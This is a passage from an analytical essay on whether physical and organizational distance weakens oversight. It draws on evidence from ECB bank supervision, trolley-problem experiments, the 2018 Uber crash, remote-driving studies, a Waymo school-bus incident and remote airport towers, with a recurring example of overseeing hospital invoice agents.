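Olsthoorn offers some reasons to think they might. A drone can fly lower and slower than an aircraft with a crew to protect, so its pilot may get a better look. A pilot far from the battlefield may also feel less frustration, peer pressure or desire for revenge. But Olsthoorn also describes an objection from Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans. Lifton thought that people who kill from far away get so little feedback from their victims that, psychologically, the victims do not exist for them. If he was right, distance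 could remove a pilot's concern for victims along with the pilot's fear. Drone crews' own accounts are more mixed than Lifton's description suggests.

The hospital clerk is not in danger but may dread facing a ward manager who is angry that a blocked payment has delayed a delivery. A contractor who never meets the manager can block the payment calmly, but can also calmly leave it blocked for a week after learning that it was genuine.

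### Seeing patterns across sites

Suppose a fraudster poses as a different supplier to each of the twelve hospitals and gives them all the same new bank account. Each clerk sees only one supplier change banks, which is common, but the central desk sees twelve unrelated suppliers move to a single account in the same week, which almost always indicates fraud.

Bank supervisors have faced a version of this problem. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2016) gives the example of Dexia, a bank supervised by separate national authorities in Belgium, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands when it collapsed in 2011 and needed a €6 billion bailout. One example can't show that a single supervisor would have prevented the collapse, and the paper argues mainly from a mathematical model of how supervisors behave.

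*Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* presents a model in which national authorities monitor multinational banks too little because they fail to coordinate. For instance, an authority that pays for a thorough inspection at home may mostly benefit depositors abroad. A supranational supervisor counts the benefits in every country, so it monitors more. This argument is about incentives as much as about what a supervisor can see. The model also predicts that, under supranational supervision, banks would expand abroad through branches more often than through separate subsidiaries, which would put more pressure on the deposit insurance fund in their home country. Some banks would not expand abroad at all.

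The hospital group could get much of this advantage without a central desk. A program that compares account numbers across all twelve hospitals could warn each clerk about the shared account. The hospitals would still have to pool their information, but they would need a central desk only to catch patterns that nobody has thought to program.

### Applying one standard

Overseers at different sites can apply the same rules very differently. In 2015 the European Banking Authority found that a substantial share of the variation in banks' risk estimates came from differences in definitions and modeling choices rather than differences in risk. *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism* (Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes, 2017) quotes this finding as a reason for central supervision. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working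 paper, adds that common rules and data leave banks less opportunity to shop for a lenient supervisor.

American banks can switch supervisors. Lim and colleagues cite one study in which banks that switched received better ratings but failed more often. They also cite work that found that banks performed better after switching and concluded that competition between supervisors is healthy. The case against letting banks choose their supervisor is therefore plausible but disputed.

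The largest test of a single standard began in November 2014, when the ECB took over direct supervision of about 130 of the euro area's most important banks, mostly those with more than €30 billion in assets. National authorities kept supervising the smaller banks, and the same rules still applied to both groups. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) studied 43 German banks that use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. The ECB took over 29 of them, and 14 stayed with the German authorities.

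The researchers compared what different banks reported about the same borrower. Suppose a toolmaker owes money to both a large bank and a small one. If the toolmaker's orders collapse, both banks should report that it has become riskier. If only the large bank reports a higher risk, and does so after the ECB takes over its supervision, the new supervisor is the likely reason.

Their main measure was the risk weight, which determines how much capital a bank must hold against a loan. If a €10 million loan has a risk weight of 50 percent, it counts as €5 million, and a bank that must hold 10.5 percent in capital needs €525,000. At a risk weight of 57 percent, it needs about €600,000. Banks prefer to report low weights, but supervisors can make them raise the figures.

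| Measure, for the same borrower | Banks the ECB took over, relative to banks that stayed |
|---|---|
| Risk weight before the takeover | 8.2 percentage points lower |
| Loss rate before the takeover | 0.6 percentage points higher |
| Change in risk weight | Up 7.1 percentage points |
| Change in estimated probability of default | Up 4.1 percent |
| Change in loss rate | No clear change |
| Change in lending | Down about 10 percent |

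The ECB, as the central supervisor, was stricter. Risk weights rose by 7 points although the loans did not lose more money. The ECB also removed the gap between large and small banks, so it applied a more uniform standard.

Size is an obvious alternative explanation, since the ECB took the bigger banks. Haselmann and colleagues tested it by comparing banks above and below a made-up cutoff of €15 billion, all of which had stayed with the national authorities, and found no difference. They also used the makeup of the ECB's teams, which combine its own staff with national supervisors. The ECB had badly underestimated the work, and four months after it started it asked for 117 more permanent posts. Because it was short of staff, the teams for its smaller banks consisted mostly of German supervisors. Without those banks, the rise in risk weights was 8.4 points. Among banks of similar size, those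 whose teams had a smaller share of German supervisors also reported higher risk weights.

Bankers had expected a stricter supervisor. Fiordelisi and colleagues followed 336 euro-area banks from 2011 to 2014 and found that the 103 due for ECB supervision cut their lending by about 5 percent relative to the others, starting in 2013. This raised their ratio of capital to assets without any clear increase in capital itself. The banks may have been preparing for the ECB's upcoming review of their loans. But the best-capitalized banks, which had least to fear from the review, cut lending about as much as the average. The reduction was also similar in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. These results show what banks expected of the ECB before it took over, and the German study suggests that they were right.

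### Stricter or more accurate?

If the central desk blocked an extra tenth of all payments at random, it would be stricter than the clerks and stop some fraud, but it would be no better at telling fraudulent invoices from legitimate ones.

Haselmann and colleagues tested this difference by ranking borrowers from riskiest to safest according to each bank's model, then checking how many defaulters were near the top. The score is 1 if the model ranked every defaulter above everyone else and 0 if it did no better than chance. For banks under the national supervisor, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 after 2014. For the banks that the ECB supervised most directly, it fell from 0.63 to 0.61. These banks' estimated default probabilities also bunched together, with 6 percent less relative spread. The researchers conclude that the ECB was fairer but less well informed.

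The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. The ECB banks' score fell only slightly and stayed above that of the smaller banks, which had more room to improve. The bunching was concentrated among the safest borrowers, where a cautious supervisor might insist on higher estimates even if it knew exactly how safe they were. *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risktaking*, by Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, used credit registers from 15 countries and found that supranational supervision reduced credit to risky firms but increased it to firms without overdue loans, so the strictness does not seem indiscriminate.

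The large banks had been reporting lower risk than the small ones while losing more, so raising their figures was probably a correction. The ECB seems to have improved the overall level of the estimates but left the models' ability to identify bad borrowers about the same or slightly worse. Identifying the bad cases matters more for an overseer of invoice agents, who has to decide which payment to stop.

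A single standard can also be wrong everywhere at once. Suppose each of the twelve clerks has a 10 percent chance of being fooled by a new kind of fraud, independently of the others. On average, 1.2 hospitals fall for it, and the chance that all twelve do is one in a trillion. A central desk with one rule and the same 10 percent chance of error has the same average, but one time in ten all twelve hospitals are fooled together. With separate clerks, someone almost certainly spots the fraud and can warn the rest. If the central desk discovers its error, however, it has the advantage of being able to correct its rule everywhere at once.

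The European standard also had a gap because the ECB did not directly supervise smaller banks. Risky lending moved to them, and they ended up holding almost all the risky corporate bonds that German banks owned. Smaller banks are easier to wind down but tend to have less sophisticated risk management, so the effect on the system is unclear. If the hospital group's desk reviewed only payments above €10,000, a fraudster would presumably learn to send invoices for €9,000.

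### Resisting capture

German bank supervision before 2014 provides good evidence that nearby supervisors can favor some banks over others. Haselmann and colleagues considered two motives. Supervisors who want to protect the local economy would be lenient with troubled banks, whose failure would hurt it. Supervisors who hope for a job at a bank, or whom banks lobby, would be lenient with large ones, which have more to offer. The researchers found no favoritism toward troubled banks and a lot toward large ones.

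They interpret this as self-interest, though nobody observed the supervisors' motives. Large banks also employ more specialists who can defend a low estimate, and a supervisor may give way to a better-prepared opponent without wanting anything in return. Motives may also differ between countries, since the leniency of US state supervisors seems to have come partly from concern for the local economy.

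The American office closures and the ECB's takeover of bank supervision in Germany changed different kinds of distance, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The closures left supervisors farther from the banks, which then took more risk, but the examiners' employer stayed the same. The takeover mostly changed who employed and led the supervisors, since the ECB is based in Frankfurt, as is the Bundesbank, which had helped supervise the German banks before. Together the studies suggest that overseers do better when they are physically close and organizationally distant, although the banks also differed greatly in size, and no study has varied both distances in one setting.

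Centralization leaves the incentive to capture an overseer in place and may increase it. If each of the twelve hospitals has its own clerk, a company that sells invoice agents to all of them would have to win over twelve people, and some would probably refuse. With a central desk, it would need to win over only the person in charge.

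## The case that distance is not itself the cause

Suppose the contractor abroad could phone the storeroom and freeze a payment, gave each employee five agents to watch instead of 20, and lost money whenever a fraudulent payment went through. People who hold the third position think distance matters only through what usually changes with it, so they expect this contractor to catch about as many wrong payments as the clerk did. They also expect a clerk to do much worse after losing the phone, the power to freeze payments or the incentive to catch fraud.

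In work on AI oversight, Sterz and colleagues come closest to this position. If their four conditions (causal power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions) are enough for effective oversight, moving an overseer can harm it only by weakening one of them. They also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, including training, exhaustion, time pressure and conflicting roles. The list does not include the overseer's location, but they do not present it as complete. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and adds advice on job design, on the grounds that a motivating job makes fitting intentions more likely.

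Restoring what overseers lose through distance can be difficult. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but warn that it can also backfire. An overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful payment through if they have only a hunch to report.

Research on dispersed organizations offers some support for the third position. O'Leary, Wilson and Metiu (2014) analyzed 2,289 comments from 1,188 people and found that colleagues can form strong bonds across large distances. Communication and a shared identity improved their relationships by making them feel close. For *The Proximity Paradox*, Downes interviewed managers whose staff worked elsewhere. Because these managers lacked context, they put more effort into getting to know their staff and ended up feeling closer to them. *Not all distance is alike* (van Zoonen, Gibbs and Sivunen,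 2025) describes the wider evidence on whether physical distance makes people feel distant as mixed. Managers who feel close to a distant team also may not oversee it well, because their fondness may make them slower to criticize it.

### Experiments that separate distance from its companions

Most people would feel more obliged to rescue a child drowning in front of them than to send money to famine victims abroad. But the two cases differ in more than distance. The rescuer sees the child directly, probably belongs to the same community, and can be fairly sure that the rescue will work. In *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013), Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann ran five experiments and found that distance does not weaken the felt duty to help once such differences are removed.

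Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, studied harm instead of help. They used the footbridge trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless a bystander, Joe, makes another workman fall from a footbridge into its path. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one version of the story. The versions differed in whether Joe was near the victim, whether he touched the victim, and whether he used "personal force", meaning force from his own muscles.

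| What Joe does | Near the victim | Touches him | Personal force | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him with his hands | Yes | Yes | Yes | 154 |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 72 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | Yes | No | No | 160 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a remote switch | No | No | No | 82 |

Participants rated how morally acceptable Joe's action was on a nine-point scale. The last two rows differ only in distance, and their ratings did not differ detectably (p = 0.74). The second and third rows differ only in personal force, and participants rated the push with the pole about 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable than the switch (p = 0.006). Touching the victim made no detectable difference.

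The result for personal force also appeared in a different story, in which someone must lighten a speedboat to save five swimmers. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), 91 people rated pushing a passenger out 2.3 on average, whether by hand or with an oar, and rated accelerating so that the passenger fell out 3.3. In a further experiment with 366 people, personal force mattered only when the harm was intended. Participants judged a character more harshly for shoving a man out of the way than for knocking him off a footbridge while running to a switch.

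Researchers studying overseers could easily mistake the effect of personal force for an effect of distance. A guard who restrains people by hand uses more personal force than one who locks doors from a control room, but is also closer to the people being controlled, so comparing the two guards can't separate the effects. Comparing the hospital clerk with the contractor avoids this problem because both stop a payment by clicking a button.

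These experiments support the third position less than they seem to. Greene and colleagues had 82 and 160 people in their two groups, so they could have missed an effect of distance of up to roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which is not much smaller than the effect they found for personal force. More importantly, both teams measured judgments about stories, not the conduct of overseers. The stories gave readers all the facts, so the experiments could not test whether a distant person would have noticed the trolley. People may also sincerely believe that they owe a distant stranger as much as a near one, yet be less attentive when monitoring the distant one on a screen late at night.

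### A crash with the overseer in the driver's seat

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's overseer was about as close as an overseer can be, both physically and organizationally. She was an Uber employee sitting in the driver's seat, with a steering wheel and a brake pedal in front of her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

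| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, which puts the pedestrian where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The system recognizes that a collision is imminent and holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
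| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The system never recognized the woman as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the label changed it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. They had also added the one-second pause so that the car would not brake hard at false alarms and the operator could take over if the danger was real. During automated driving, Uber switched off the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations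 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator as the only safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The street was lit and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

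The operator therefore had the information and authority she needed, without delay. She failed at the first step, noticing, and the reasons had little to do with location. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and people tend to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and concluded that it becomes more likely as automation improves.

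She also lacked two things that might have kept her attentive. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to simplify the recording, so that it could run more cars. The NTSB regarded the second person as both an extra observer and a reminder to the first of what the job was. Each car also had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked hers. When Uber reviewed videos, usually after someone had reported a problem, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in under a year.

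The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak operator supervision as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human error, argues that this blames the operator for a lapse that her working conditions had made predictable. On either view, having an overseer in the car was not enough to prevent the crash.

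The crash also weakens the argument that overseers are careful when they share the consequences. The operator was in the car but unhurt, and the person in danger was outside it.

However, the crash supports only half of the third position. It shows that a near overseer can fail when the job is monotonous and nobody checks on her, but not that a remote overseer with a better job would have done well. A single crash is also weak evidence of how often near overseers fail. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and investigators did not count how often an operator had prevented an accident.

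Uber's remedies kept the overseer in the car and changed the conditions of the job. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again had two people. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also moved the people responsible for operational safety and training into a department independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. Two of these remedies added distance, since the supervisor reviewed the video from outside the car and the safety staff no longer reported to operations.

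Nobody knows how well the remedies worked, because Uber restarted on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Another developer has since acquired the unit, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### If distance usually brings these losses, is it a cause?

Someone who favors closeness can accept all this evidence and still object. High altitude makes climbers ill by depriving them of oxygen, but nobody concludes that altitude is harmless. Similarly, if overseers who are moved away nearly always lose information and authority, an organization deciding where to put them should count distance as a cause, even if distance would not matter with everything else equal.

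This is the best argument against the third position, and evidence from banking supports it. The effect of closing bank supervisors' local offices did not shrink over three decades, even though communications improved.

Fixing one problem with remote work can also leave another in place. Hu, Hinds and colleagues (2022), in *A "Distance Matters" Paradox*, observed a remote organization for ten months and found that its teams collaborated very well internally but struggled to work with each other. An overseer often comes from outside the team that does the work, so good collaboration within the team may not help the overseer much.

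The objection is stronger for some losses than for others. The contractor's staff cannot walk to the storeroom because they are abroad, so distance causes that loss. But the contractor's fee for each closed case is a term of the contract, and the hospital group could have written the same incentive into the clerk's pay. Distance therefore doesn't cause the fee's effects, even if offshore contracts often include such a fee.

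Even when distance does cause losses in oversight, they might be repaired without moving the overseer closer. The way to test the competing positions is to add a communication channel, a rule or more staff, and see whether remote overseers then perform as well as near ones.

Suppose the hospital group installs a camera in each storeroom and lets whoever oversees the agents freeze a payment. Clerks oversee the agents at some hospitals and the contractor does at others, all with the same equipment and powers. The group then measures the share of wrong payments that each catches.

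| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 80% | 82% |
| Contractor | 60% | 81% |
| Gap | 20 points | 1 point |

This result would favor the third position, because the contractor is still abroad and the gap has nearly closed. But if the clerks had risen to 95 percent and the contractor to 82, most of the gap would remain. A manager who compared the contractor's new rate only with the clerks' old one would wrongly conclude that the equipment had made up for distance.

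The test is fair only if people who hold the third position say in advance which repair should work. Otherwise they can explain away any failure by pointing to a channel nobody has tried. The repair also has to last, since staff may stop answering the contractor's calls after a few months, and it has to be affordable. If the cameras and extra staff cost more than the clerks did, the hospital group would do better to keep its clerks, even if the third position is right about the cause.

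### What would favor each position

The same test applies to each part of the overseer's job, although the evidence that would settle it differs.

| Question | Favors closeness | Favors remote or central oversight | Favors other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do remote overseers understand the situation? | They misjudge it even with every feed and contact they ask for | They understand it better, because they have data that people on site lack | The gap closes once they get a specific missing view or briefing |
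| Do they care about the people affected? | Concern falls with distance even when they see the same harm | They stay concerned and judge more calmly | Concern depends on what they see and can decide, wherever they sit |
| Do they step in, and do others obey? | Staff resist distant orders even when the overseer has formal power | They step in more readily, because they have no local friendships to protect | Results depend on authority and a fast, reliable connection |
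| Should they work for the organization they oversee? | Insiders find more, because colleagues confide in them | Outsiders report more problems, and are right about them | Results depend on access, pay and job security, whoever the employer is |
| Can one team oversee many AI agents? | Embedded overseers catch more even with equal workloads | A central team catches problems that no single site could see | Results depend on the number of agents per person and the quality of the alerts |

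Whether distance itself reduces overseers' concern about harm is particularly hard to test, because overseers who are far from harm usually also see it only on a screen. French drone crews stationed near the fighting help separate the effects of distance and screens, since they still watch the war through a camera.

The answers could favor different positions. A phone line to the storeroom might let the contractor understand a delivery as well as the clerk does without giving the contractor any more reason to care about the ward that runs out of gloves.

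## Whether a remote overseer can understand the situation

When a driverless robotaxi cannot determine what to do, it can request help from a person in an office. That person has to work out from a video feed what is happening on a street they may never have visited. The contractor abroad faces a similar problem when a payment alert appears, but has a log instead of video. Remote driving is easier to study because researchers can show people a road on a screen and measure what they understand.

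### What a screen leaves out

In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 professional remote drivers from five companies and interviewed four. The drivers found distances harder to judge on a flat image. They also had difficulty judging speed, because they could not feel the car accelerate and had a different field of view.

A driver in a car can lean forward to see past a parked van, but a remote driver sees only what the camera shows, which made T-junctions difficult. When the connection is weak, software compresses the video and small details disappear.

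A silent feed also removes useful clues. When Mutzenich and colleagues prepared the driving clips for their 2021 experiment, they noticed that road noise probably helped viewers judge things like the car's speed. They removed it because some viewers might have had their speakers off. Hardin and colleagues' drivers disagreed about sound, though three said it made them feel safer and more in control.

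The drivers considered local knowledge essential. Someone who knows the streets expects pedestrians outside a certain school and slows down before a junction where the signal tends to drop. A better camera does not provide this kind of soft information, which is similar to what bank examiners pick up in their own district.

Remote overseers also receive information about the situation late, and if they join partway through, they have missed what happened earlier.

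People can adapt to much of this. Some of the drivers felt used to the delay after one or two drives, while others needed six to eight weeks. One said it took up to six months for the brain to be "fully re-programmed." Even so, 69 percent found remote driving more stressful than supervising from inside the car, and nobody found it less stressful. The survey included only working drivers who had completed their training, so it shows that some people can learn to drive remotely, but not how many would fail.

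### Watching, steering and answering a question cold

How much an overseer needs to know, and how quickly, depends on the task. They may watch a system continuously, steer it by remote control, or answer a question about a scene they have just joined.

Watching continuously gives people time to build up a picture of the situation. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants rebuilt the scene by placing cars on an overhead view. They came closer to the right number of cars after longer clips. But watching for hours is dull, and the Uber operator in Tempe failed to notice a pedestrian in time even though she had been in the car for the whole trip.

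It is unclear whether people notice more when they are driving than when they are only watching. Mutzenich's doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), cites one study in which people remembered hazards better when they controlled the car than when they were passengers, and another in which people spotted hazards faster on a video than while driving.

A remote driver needs an accurate, current picture to steer, because they must keep correcting the car's course. Delay and poor depth perception therefore do the most harm during steering.

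When someone is asked a question about a vehicle they have not been monitoring, a short delay matters little because the vehicle has often stopped. But they do not know what led up to the question. A car waiting behind a delivery van looks much like a car waiting behind a van that someone abandoned an hour ago. One of Hardin and colleagues' drivers could not imagine wanting to take over a car from a colleague during a drive, because it takes time to get oriented.

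The contractor's staff would mostly work without prior context, since nobody can follow 20 invoice agents payment by payment. A clerk who has dealt with the glove supplier for years already knows the history that the contractor has to look up.

### How long it takes to understand a scene

Mutzenich tested how well people could answer without prior context. She filmed short clips from the roof of a parked car. Each showed a problem that might make an automated vehicle ask for help, such as cones across the road, a closed gate or a workman giving hand signals. Viewers had to decide whether the car should continue, turn left, turn right or reverse.

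She recruited 52 people and had usable data for 47. Each participant watched 60 clips of up to 29 seconds. They watched half the clips on a monitor, dragging the picture around with a mouse, and the other half in a virtual reality headset, turning their head to look around.

| | Monitor and mouse | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to decide | 5.81 seconds | 4.65 seconds |
| Estimated chance of a correct decision | 92 percent | 96 percent |
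| Share of viewing time spent looking ahead | 67 percent | 84 percent |

People who didn't know what had happened before could usually make sense of a street in about five seconds, and the headset roughly halved their errors. That is fast enough for a stopped car. But a car moving at 35 mph would travel about 90 meters in the time viewers needed at the monitor, so nobody should rely on an answer from someone who has just started watching in an emergency.

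The results probably make the task look easier than it is. The research team rejected 22 of its 90 clips because the right answer was debatable, but a real car may be especially likely to request help with such scenes. Part of the headset's advantage may have come from viewers' clumsiness with the mouse. The headset may not help with steering, as Mutzenich cites an earlier trial in which people who drove a real vehicle through a headset had several collisions in narrow streets.

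Viewers needed more time for ambiguous scenes, about 26 percent more for closed gates than for construction sites. In one clip, a security guard stood near the gate, and some viewers may have waited to see whether he would open it, while a person at the gate could have asked him.

In another of Mutzenich's experiments, 94 people watched 16 clips filmed from a moving car and typed answers to three questions after each. The questions followed Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A viewer might have to recall the color of the traffic lights, explain why the car was waiting, or predict which way it would go next.

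Viewers got only about half the answers right, and did about equally well at all three levels. When Mutzenich counted only the correct answers that viewers felt confident about, the scores fell sharply, so some of the other correct answers were probably guesses.

She also tested whether more information would help. Sound made no difference, and viewers did slightly worse when a rear-view picture appeared in the corner of the screen. No question required the rear view, so the picture could only distract them, and remote drivers may still need a mirror. But the experiment shows that an irrelevant feed can do harm, which the hospital group should consider before it adds twelve storeroom cameras to the contractor's screens.

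Neither experiment tested anyone at the scene. A driver in the car might also have forgotten the color of the lights, so we can't tell from the 50 percent score how much understanding is lost to distance. According to Lu, Happee and de Winter, research has shown that even drivers in the car need about seven seconds to regain awareness after looking away from the road. That task differs from Mutzenich's, so the times aren't directly comparable, but the finding suggests that an inattentive person in the car may not understand the situation much sooner than an attentive person in an office.

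### How far a car moves during a delay

Latency is the delay between an event and its appearance on the overseer's screen, or between a command and its effect. Its cost in distance is simple to calculate:

Distance traveled = speed × delay

A car at 35 mph moves 15.6 meters per second, so it travels 3.9 meters in 250 milliseconds. A person watching with that delay sees the car about 4 meters behind its true position. If a command takes just as long to reach the car, the car travels nearly 8 meters before it can respond, even if the person reacts instantly.

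In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their delays. The table shows how far a vehicle moving at 35 mph travels during each reported delay.

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 (500 at worst) | 1.6 to 2.2 meters (7.8 at worst) |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | 2.3 meters |
| Nuro | 200 | 3.1 meters |
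| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | 3.9 meters |
| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 back | 4.7 meters, then 1.3 |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | 5.2 meters at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Unknown |

Moving Waymo's assistants from the United States to the Philippines therefore adds about 1.6 meters at this speed. May Mobility's worst case exceeds its own average by more than that, so a bad connection can add more delay than moving the assistants overseas. Motional's figures show that the delay can be much longer in one direction than in the other.

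How much a delay matters depends on whether the remote person is steering. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance, in which the car keeps driving itself. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels about 1.1 meters during a 250-millisecond delay.

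A steady delay may also be easier to handle than a changing one. Hardin and colleagues cite studies in which a total delay above 150 milliseconds sharply increased drivers' workload, and others in which variation in the delay contributed most to workload. This makes sense, because a driver can learn to offset a steady delay by turning slightly early but cannot learn to anticipate one that keeps changing. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator experiment on latency, is more reassuring. It judged its participants' performance "good enough", but concluded that researchers still need to study remote operation in real conditions.

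An incident in Texas casts doubt on what all seven companies told Markey's office, that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, including advice based on an outdated picture. If that is right, a remote assistant's misunderstanding would waste time but not cause an accident.

### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop on this kind of road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

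NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that three other cars then passed the bus before the Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

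Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture, and whether the agent had a US driver's license. Delay is a weak explanation because the agent was in the United States, where Waymo reports an average delay of 150 milliseconds. The bus was also standing still, so even a picture several seconds old would probably have shown much the same scene. Given the agent's location, the case isn't evidence against overseas staff either.

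Alternatively, the lights may have been hard to see on the screen, or the agent may have looked at the picture too briefly. In either case, the agent would have missed the signals. The agent may also have misunderstood the scene, seeing other cars passing and concluding that the bus was not loading. A better camera would help with only some of these problems. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know exactly what the agent saw and for how long.

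Five other vehicles passed the same bus in clear daylight, so a person in the car might not have stopped either. The comparison is loose, because those drivers may have understood the signals and ignored them, whereas the agent only had to report what the signals were.

The car's software also played a part. It had stopped correctly, but it accepted a wrong answer about lights and stop arms that were in front of its cameras. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo had already filed with the US road safety regulator in December 2025, describes a related fault in which cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again too early. The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles. Remote agents were therefore not to blame for all of Waymo's school bus violations.

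The update may not have solved the problem. Reuters reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March.

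The NTSB had not determined the cause of the January incident when it published its preliminary account in March 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The case shows that a remote person can misread a simple scene and that a car may act on the mistake, but it does not yet show that distance caused the mistake.

### Hours of video over Uruzgan

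The Austin agent had little time to study the scene, but the crew of a Predator drone had more than three hours on February 21, 2010. From an air base in Nevada, the crew watched three vehicles drive through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan and mistook the civilian passengers for fighters who threatened American and Afghan troops in the area. US helicopters attacked the vehicles and killed as many as 23 people.

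Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's investigation, found that the drone crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting had deprived the commander on the ground of vital information. He also faulted command posts for failing to give the commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat.

The crew could see the vehicles, so the main failure was in understanding what they saw. They expected an attack and interpreted the scene to fit that expectation. Arkin hoped that armed robots would avoid this tendency, but the crew in Nevada showed it even though they were in no danger.

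Distance alone cannot explain the error, because other people just as far away read the video better. Analysts watching the same feed from a base in Florida reported children with the vehicles, but the crew doubted these reports and played them down. The helicopter pilots were much closer than either group, but they attacked based on what others had told them.

Important information was therefore lost between people as well as between the site and the screen. A sharper picture might have helped the crew, and so might a rule requiring the analysts' doubts to reach the commander unedited. The hospital group could face the same problem if a contractor employee notices an odd-looking invoice and a supervisor, expecting another false alarm, reports it to the hospital as routine.

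This is one case, and people know about it because it ended so badly. It cannot show how often drone crews identify vehicles correctly, or whether soldiers at a roadblock would have made fewer mistakes.

### Where a remote view can be better

Airports offer the best evidence that a remote view can be good enough for demanding work. In 2015, controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, began directing aircraft at Örnsköldsvik Airport. London City Airport followed in 2021, and its controllers now work more than 100 kilometers away. They watch the runway on a wall of screens fed by cameras on a mast.

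The screens can show things that a window cannot. A controller can zoom in on an aircraft, and software can label it with its call sign and altitude. A controller in an ordinary tower has to look down at a separate display and match the information there to the aircraft outside. Infrared cameras can also help at night, when a person at a window sees little.

Regulators evidently consider it safe for these airports to operate this way, but that does not show that remote controllers make fewer errors than controllers in a tower. Showing that would require comparing similar airports with similar traffic.

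Remote towers also avoid several of the losses that affect robotaxi assistants. The cameras do not move, and the controllers watch the same runways every day, so they learn the site. They follow the traffic continuously and can ask a pilot by radio what is happening. A robotaxi assistant may see a different street with every call and have nobody to ask. The success of remote towers is therefore better evidence that remote oversight can work for a contractor who always handles the same hospital than for one who gets the next alert from any of the twelve.

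Ships are another promising case because officers on the bridge already rely on radar, electronic charts and other vessels' position signals in fog and darkness, and a control room on shore can receive all of these. Delay also matters less, since a cargo ship at 12 knots moves only about 1.5 meters in 250 milliseconds and needs far longer than that to turn. But an officer on shore cannot feel the ship roll or notice an unfamiliar vibration, and a satellite link may fail far from land. The argument for shore control still relies more on what the equipment can do than on long experience of how well people use it.

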